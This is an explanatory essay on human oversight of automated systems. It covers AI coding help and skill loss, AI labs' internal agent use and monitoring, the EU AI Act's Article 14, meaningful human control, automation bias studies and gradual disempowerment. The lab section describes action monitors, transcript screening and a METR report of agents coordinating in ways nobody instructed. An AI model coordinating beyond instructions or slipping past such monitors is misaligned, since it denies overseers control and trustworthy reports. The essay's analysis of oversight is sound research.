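Reviewers can only catch mistakes that they understand, and some of that understanding comes from writing code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help hinders this learning. They randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups and gave them up to 35 minutes for two small tasks in Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. One task was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. One group could use a chat assistant that could see their code and write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

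The AI group scored an average of 50% and the other group 67%. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging, which means finding out why code fails. Programmers without AI had run into and fixed more errors, so they had practised what the debugging questions tested. The work was done at Anthropic, and *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the AI group's score as 17% lower, but a drop of 17 percentage points from 67% is a drop of about a quarter.

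Within the AI group, results varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four people who left all the coding to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%, nearly as much as the group without AI. Four who repeatedly asked the assistant to find or check their errors were the slowest and scored lowest, at 24%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn and would perhaps have scored well with any tool.

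Other trials suggest that how people use AI matters more than whether they have access to it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had the assistant explain concepts gained the most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they had to work alone. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI assistance improved immediate results but harmed later unaided work, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

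Observational evidence from competitive programming is also mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practice and contests. Ordinary users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this was not true of users on the rosters of elite international competitions. Those competitions do not allow AI, so people who had let it replace their practice would probably have failed to qualify.

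Shen and Tamkin's trial provides suggestive but indirect evidence about supervisors of coding agents. It tested people immediately after half an hour of learning and did not measure how much experienced programmers forget. Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, although more than half reported at least seven years of coding. The assistant answered questions in a chat window rather than doing the work itself. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with an agent, because the user needs to think less about what to ask. That seems likely, but a programmer who carefully reads an agent's finished change might learn from it, much as the chess grandmasters may have learned from AlphaZero's moves.

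A programmer who starts her career with an agent may never learn to work without one. Bainbridge had a similar worry about later generations of plant operators, and suggested a short period of manual work in each shift. A programming team could easily try this by giving new members some tasks to complete without AI. It would slow the team down a little, and a manager with a target for merged changes has little reason to allow it.

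### Agents inside the AI laboratories

AI companies now use coding agents to develop their next models, so mistakes that reviewers miss could affect the tools that other programmers will use. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures on this work, based on their own measurements.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic estimated Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. On the scale used, which comes from the nonprofit Epoch AI, "leads" means that AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint gives the starting share as under 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives it as 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous. Because the definition of "leads" includes human supervision,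 the 26% figure doesn't show how closely anyone supervised.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the preceding six months, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would have taken a person four to eight hours. People still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. OpenAI used another AI program to judge success and excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain.

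By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person in its research organisation worked. A researcher who spent all day watching agents could therefore give about 19 minutes to each hour of the agents' work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

Human code review is now the constraint inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If a change takes three days to write and one to review, an agent that writes ten times faster cuts the total from four days to 1.3. Even an infinitely fast agent would save only another 0.3 of a day, so any larger gain has to come from shortening the review.

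Anthropic uses software to check the agents' actions. One monitor screens every action before it happens. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked over 20,000, about one in 47,000. A second monitor checks records of finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those a week reach a person. That is few enough for people to give each case serious attention, but they see only what the monitors have selected.

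Monitors that examine one agent at a time may also miss what several do together. METR (August 2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents under test in July 2026 coordinated in ways nobody had instructed. Anthropic says its monitoring is designed to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

Outsiders have reason to want these figures checked. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey about the use of its models, citing the survey's sample size and how its questions were framed. The September index avoids some of the problems of a survey by drawing on work records, such as internal messages, but Anthropic still decided which work to count and how to rate it.

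Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. They could test the monitors by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If they read 500 and found no serious problems, they could be fairly confident that fewer than about six in a thousand unflagged transcripts contained one. To be equally confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, they would have to read about 30,000 and again find no serious problems. At ten minutes each, that would take one person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

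## Two standards for human control: the EU's oversight duty and meaningful human control

Anthropic decides for itself how many of its agents' transcripts a person reads. In the European Union, organisations that supply or use certain AI systems will soon have a legal duty to arrange human oversight. Philosophers have proposed meaningful human control as a standard for deciding whether people control a machine that acts on its own. The legal duty centres on the person who watches the machine, while the philosophers' standard applies to everyone who designs, deploys or uses it. A joint system can therefore meet one standard and fail the other.

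### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's oversight duty is in Article 14 of the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, and covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, requires that people can oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse the supplier could reasonably foresee.

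The supplier must design the system so that an overseer can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. She must be able to ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case. She also needs a stop button, or something similar, that halts the system in a safe state, which was Bainbridge's condition too. The design must also help her stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple system may need less.

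The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* notes that Article 26(2) separately requires the deployer to choose overseers with competence, training and authority. A company that sells signal software might add a screen that explains why a green light ran long and tell the city to review the timings every week. The city would then have to assign a competent engineer and let her act on what she found. Los Angeles developed its own signal system, and a European city that did the same could have both sets of duties.

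This division works least well for automation bias. The provider has to help overseers stay aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many cases they handle in an hour and whether a manager questions them each time they disagree with the machine. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from 2025, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. It is much harder to check whether an operator still has a warning in mind at the end of a night shift than to check that the manual contains one.

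The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have verified it separately, although the law can exempt the police and border authorities. The benefit of a second check depends on how independent it is of the first. If each person misses 70% of the machine's mistakes for unrelated reasons, both will miss 49% of them. The second check adds almost nothing if the same strong resemblance fools both people.

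### Whether an adaptive signal is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. A program that times a city's signals helps manage road traffic, but it may not meet the Act's definition of an AI system or a safety component.

The Act is not meant to cover software that runs entirely on rules written by people. The classic version of SCATS, which uses a fixed formula to choose among engineers' plans, may therefore be exempt. A program that has learned from past traffic to predict jams would be much more likely to count as AI.

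It is harder to decide whether the timing program is a safety component. As adopted in 2024, the Act defined a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. For infrastructure, its introductory notes describe a narrower group: components that directly protect people or equipment but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, such as a water-pressure monitor. At a junction, this description best fits the separate device that guards against conflicting greens. The timing program cannot override that device, and a failure of the program usually causes delay.

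Delay can also endanger people, since a pedestrian who faces a very long red may cross against it, and a queue may trap an ambulance or stretch back over a railway crossing. But if such indirect dangers were enough, nearly all traffic software would be a safety component, which is hard to reconcile with the word "directly". An ordinary adaptive program therefore probably falls outside Annex III, so the oversight duty would not apply to it. A program that detects a slow pedestrian and holds the cars until she has crossed would probably be covered, because its purpose is to protect her.

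The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, may eventually settle some of these cases, though the Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and may change. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft classifies a system only by its intended purpose, and human involvement does not take it out of the high-risk class. A city could not avoid the duty by having an engineer approve every timing. A supplier might have more room, since the law may treat a program sold to cut delay differently from a similar one sold to prevent collisions.

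These duties do not apply yet. For Annex III systems, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted that summer, postponed them. The law firm Arthur Cox gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

### Tracking and tracing

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over weapons that select their own targets. Campaigners and governments wanted people to keep control of such weapons but had no detailed account of what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its account on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. For example, someone with a severe fear of open spaces may accept that she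 has good reason to run outside and help a stranger but be unable to do it, so her behaviour does not respond to that reason.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned the two parts of the theory into conditions for machines. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Whether a system meets this condition depends on what it would do if the reasons or the facts were different, so a good record is not enough. Their example is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did very well, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

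Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is not under meaningful human control, because nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

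Neither condition requires anyone to watch the machine. A designer or a legislator can exercise control from a distance, and an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on may have none. Control in this sense also doesn't require a good outcome. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war is in control of it and is therefore to blame.

Some military researchers think meaningful human control is too restrictive. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. The paper proposes that a commander state the purpose and limits of a mission and leave the method to subordinates, some of which may be machines. It also reports that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".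 The criticism applies to proposals that a person should approve each attack. It has less force against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, because a commander's stated purpose is one of the human reasons a machine could track.

### Properties that designers can build in

Engineers can do little with an instruction to make a system track moral reasons. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposed four properties that designers could work towards.

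- The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", meaning the situations in which it ought to operate as well as those it can handle, and the AI stays within it. A hammer can injure a person, but its proper use is to drive nails. Waymo's taxis could cross a dark junction, which did not settle whether hundreds of them should stay on the road in a blackout.
- The people and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations of the situation. In Gurugram, the cameras cover only the front of a long queue while the police can see the rest, so the two are bound to disagree about what a junction needs.
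- A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system.
- There are explicit links between what the AI does and what people do who know they are morally responsible. Los Angeles's list of junctions has such a link where an entry reads "No per Metro", though it explains a setting and not any particular green light.

When a car drives itself but the driver must take over in an emergency, the driver's responsibility often does not match their ability to act. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites research in which drivers took between two and 26 seconds to resume control. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 56 metres in two seconds and 720 metres in 26. A driver who has to react within 100 metres may be blamed for a crash they had no real chance of preventing.

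Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues drew up their list of properties by brainstorming across several disciplines and illustrated them with automated cars and hiring software. The list is therefore a plausible set of design aims, but not evidence that systems with these properties are easier to control.

Other researchers have applied tracking and tracing to streets where automated cars mix with ordinary drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. They argue that each of the usual proposals gives up something of value. If automated cars imitate human drivers, their designers end up deciding which traffic laws the cars may break. Devices that make people behave more predictably, such as speed limiters, restrict their freedom. Handing control back to the driver in difficult moments brings back the problem of drivers taking over too slowly.

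Their alternative ranks the people whose reasons the street should respond to. In their example of a zebra crossing, pedestrians are at the bottom, followed by people in vehicles, then the vehicles' designers, with the road authority at the top. The system follows the lowest group whose wishes are compatible with those of every group above it. If a pedestrian is crossing lawfully, the cars stop, even if a driver tries to keep going. If someone stands on the crossing just to hold up traffic, priority passes to the people in the vehicles. They may sound the horn or drive around him, but the authority's safety rules still protect him.

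Under this scheme, people who never touch the controls can still influence what happens. However, the scheme assumes that cars can recognise a bad intention, when a man standing on a crossing may instead be confused or ill. It also works best when one person is breaking the law, because the law then settles whose reasons should prevail.

### A junction where the override works and tracking fails

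The two standards lead to different conclusions about the signal that keeps cutting delay until it has halved the junction's capacity. Suppose the law treats the program as high-risk and the city has trained an operator to oversee it. She can read its output, knows about automation bias and can return the junction to a fixed schedule at any time. On most readings, the city and its supplier have complied with Article 14.

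She still has no reason to use the override. Every adjustment reduces delay for the cars on the road that day, and her display shows the program working as its designers intended. Article 14 requires that she understand the system's limits, which can fairly be read to mean that somebody must tell her drivers will respond to the timings. A good provider would put that warning in the manual. But the article's purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and longer journeys do not obviously threaten any of these, so the provider could leave the warning out without clearly breaking the law.

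The signal fails the tracking condition. A city retimes signals so that people can get where they are going, and today's delay is a convenient stand-in for that aim, much as snow was for wolves. The program would not switch to another timing even if it would let twice as many people through once drivers had adapted. Smith's P0 rule tracks the city's reason more closely, except where long queues or moderate traffic make it fail.

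The program may also fail the tracing condition. A mathematician at the supplier might know that retiming can destroy capacity but assume that the city checks for it. The city's engineer knows that residents will blame her for the queues, but she has never heard of the effect. If she reads Smith's 1979 paper, she will have the knowledge as well as the responsibility, and the program will satisfy tracing. It will still fail tracking until she changes what it optimises, which she can now do. The operator's override under Article 14 would also become more useful, because somebody could tell the operator when to use it.

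### Whose reasons the signal should track

The example is easier than most because everyone loses when capacity falls. Usually some people gain from a timing at the expense of others. Suppose that in an hour, bus priority at a junction saves 240 passengers 20 seconds each and delays 900 drivers by six seconds each. The passengers gain 4,800 seconds in total and the drivers lose 5,400. A program that minimises total travel time would not give buses priority, but one that gave extra weight to public transport to reduce traffic in the long run would.

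Neither program takes the residents into account. If the timing sends 300 more cars an hour down their street, they get more noise and a more dangerous road but lose no travel time. To track their reasons, the city would need a limit on through traffic or a way to compare a quieter street with a faster bus. Even with more detectors, the city would have to decide how much the quiet is worth.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons, but deliberately leave open whose reasons those should be. They acknowledge that people who accept the tracking condition may disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which reasons are relevant. The ranking for the zebra crossing does not resolve this. Drivers, bus passengers and residents may all be behaving lawfully, so the authority's decisions do not exclude any group's reasons.

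The most workable answer may be for the traffic signal to track a ranking set by a body that all three groups can vote out. Elected councillors are entitled to decide that a full bus matters more than a short queue. The Los Angeles Council's direction on transit was too vague for anyone to test whether a signal followed it. A usable ranking would specify how many seconds a driver should wait to save a bus passenger one second, and how much through traffic a residential street should take.

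A public ranking could still be unfair. A council might send traffic past its poorest residents because few of them vote, and a signal that followed that ranking faithfully would pass the tracking test. The residents would at least know who made the decision. If the ranking were not public, they would face what Calvert and colleagues call a public accountability gap, in which citizens cannot get an explanation for a public agency's decisions.

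### Overseers who miss the machine's mistakes

Both standards rely on people at some point, and Article 14 relies on them to notice when the machine is wrong. Researchers who study automation have argued that people are least likely to notice errors when a machine is good but imperfect. People stay alert around a machine that often fails, and if it almost never fails, their inattention does little harm. Inattention is more dangerous with machines between these extremes, and neither expertise nor training does much to prevent it.

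A better program could lead to worse decisions if its overseer relaxes. In an invented example, a poor program makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and a wary overseer catches 180, leaving 20. An improved program makes 50, but the overseer has relaxed and catches 15, leaving 35. An excellent program makes five, so only five remain even if the overseer catches none.

The same researchers conclude that organisations should not let a machine take over a high-stakes decision unless it is significantly better at it than people. They would also divide large decisions into parts, automate only those that machines do very reliably, and give people real work on the rest. A weaker program could still provide a second opinion. This advice suits passport checks or medical scans, where somebody eventually learns the right answer and can count the errors. It is harder to apply to a city's signals, which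 can be wrong for a year without any single mistake that a person could catch.

Recent experiments support the worry about overseers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had received 20 hours of training in AI and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% in the other group.

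If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower. The doctors still earned more than 60% of the marks on them, so they did not simply copy the AI. But AI training, which is part of what European deployers will have to provide, did not prevent a large drop in scores. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better without the recommendations.

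The European Commission's own Joint Research Centre tested oversight on a larger scale, and its results are a bigger problem for the law. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), it had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Even a careful overseer could miss discrimination, because they see one applicant at a time and it may show up only across hundreds of decisions. The operator at the junction likewise sees each evening's queue but not the trend.

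The effort of correcting a machine also matters. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when they had to correct the ones they rejected. Shen and Tamkin's trial with programmers suggested that people who learn a skill with AI help may also be less able to correct the AI later.

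Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued more broadly that people generally cannot do what such policies expect of them. He added that the policies may even cause harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame the person overseeing it when it goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that case before the agency could go ahead.

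This would move the main check to a time when nobody is tired or in a hurry. For a traffic signal, a city might have to show in simulation that the timings still work after drivers change their routes, which the operator could never check from her desk. But some evidence can come only from real use, so a strict rule could keep out a program that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would replace. Small trials with a fixed end date would probably have to count as evidence.

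Green's argument does not justify removing overseers, because the doctors in Pakistan resisted many of the planted errors and a person with a stop button can deal with a failure that no review foresaw. But the argument does suggest reading the word "effectively" in Article 14 as a claim that somebody should test. A deployer could plant known errors in an overseer's ordinary work. If she catches only one in ten, then even if her training and screen are good, the deployer should not count her as a safeguard.

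Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account accommodates this evidence better, because they argue that designers must find out whether people are in practice able and motivated to do the tasks assigned to them. But tracing requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain, so a system could satisfy it through a knowledgeable designer who left the company years ago. A city that adopted the standard would do well to require that this person still work at the company and have the authority to change the system.

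### Losing influence without losing control of any one system

Both standards examine one system at a time. Each landlord who used RealPage's software might easily have met them, since the program served his wish to earn more and he could reject its advice. Tenants may still have faced rents that no landlord had set alone. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make a similar argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think people could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system ever escapes control or tries to seize power.

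The argument starts from why these institutions serve people. They do so partly because of votes and laws, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, each company has a reason to replace its staff before its rivals do, and governments have similar reasons. A strike is a serious problem for a government if the strikers provide half of the country's tax revenue, but if they provide a twentieth, the government can wait for them to give up.

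Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area would worsen losses in the others. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, and the resulting laws may make it easier to replace people. AI systems that write much of what people read could shift what voters want, without anyone intending it. Past some point, people might be unable to reverse the change. Smith's signal is similar on a small scale, since each step helps somebody but the outcome is bad for everyone. It shows that such a process is possible, but not whether a whole society would follow it.

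One objection is that people would still own the machines and have the vote. Retired people have no labour to withdraw, yet politicians compete hard for their support. The reply is that courts, police and officials must enforce ownership and votes, and that pensioners live in countries that still rely on workers. Both points seem right. People who don't work evidently have influence through their votes, but nobody has seen how much influence votes give people when hardly anyone's labour is needed.

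A stronger objection is that AI systems that truly served their users would warn them of gradual disempowerment. People could then agree on a remedy, such as a tax on automated production, long before they lost the power to pass one. On this view, gradual disempowerment happens only if the AI gives bad or disloyal advice, a problem researchers already work on. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on disloyal advice. A company's AI may faithfully advise it that it will fail unless it replaces its staff as quickly as its competitors do. Even if the company knows that the overall result is bad, it cannot stop the others.

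Governments sometimes solve problems of this kind, for example by limiting working hours for every employer at once. Better advice might make such agreements easier to reach. The argument is also weaker if people act while they still have leverage. It is stronger if countries also feel they must keep up with one another, because no government can pass a law for all of them.

Machines have replaced an enormous amount of human work since the eighteenth century, while many working people gained the vote and much higher wages. But those machines left plenty of work that only people could do, and often made it more valuable. This history is reassuring only if AI also leaves plenty of such work, and economists disagree about whether it will.

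Countries that depend on oil revenue offer another comparison, because their governments can raise money without taxing many workers. Several give their citizens little say, although political scientists dispute how far oil is the cause. Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a settled democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Its experience supports the critics of Kulveit and colleagues, who think people can keep their influence when the state depends less on their work. It also suggests that democratic institutions need to be in place before the oil revenue arrives.
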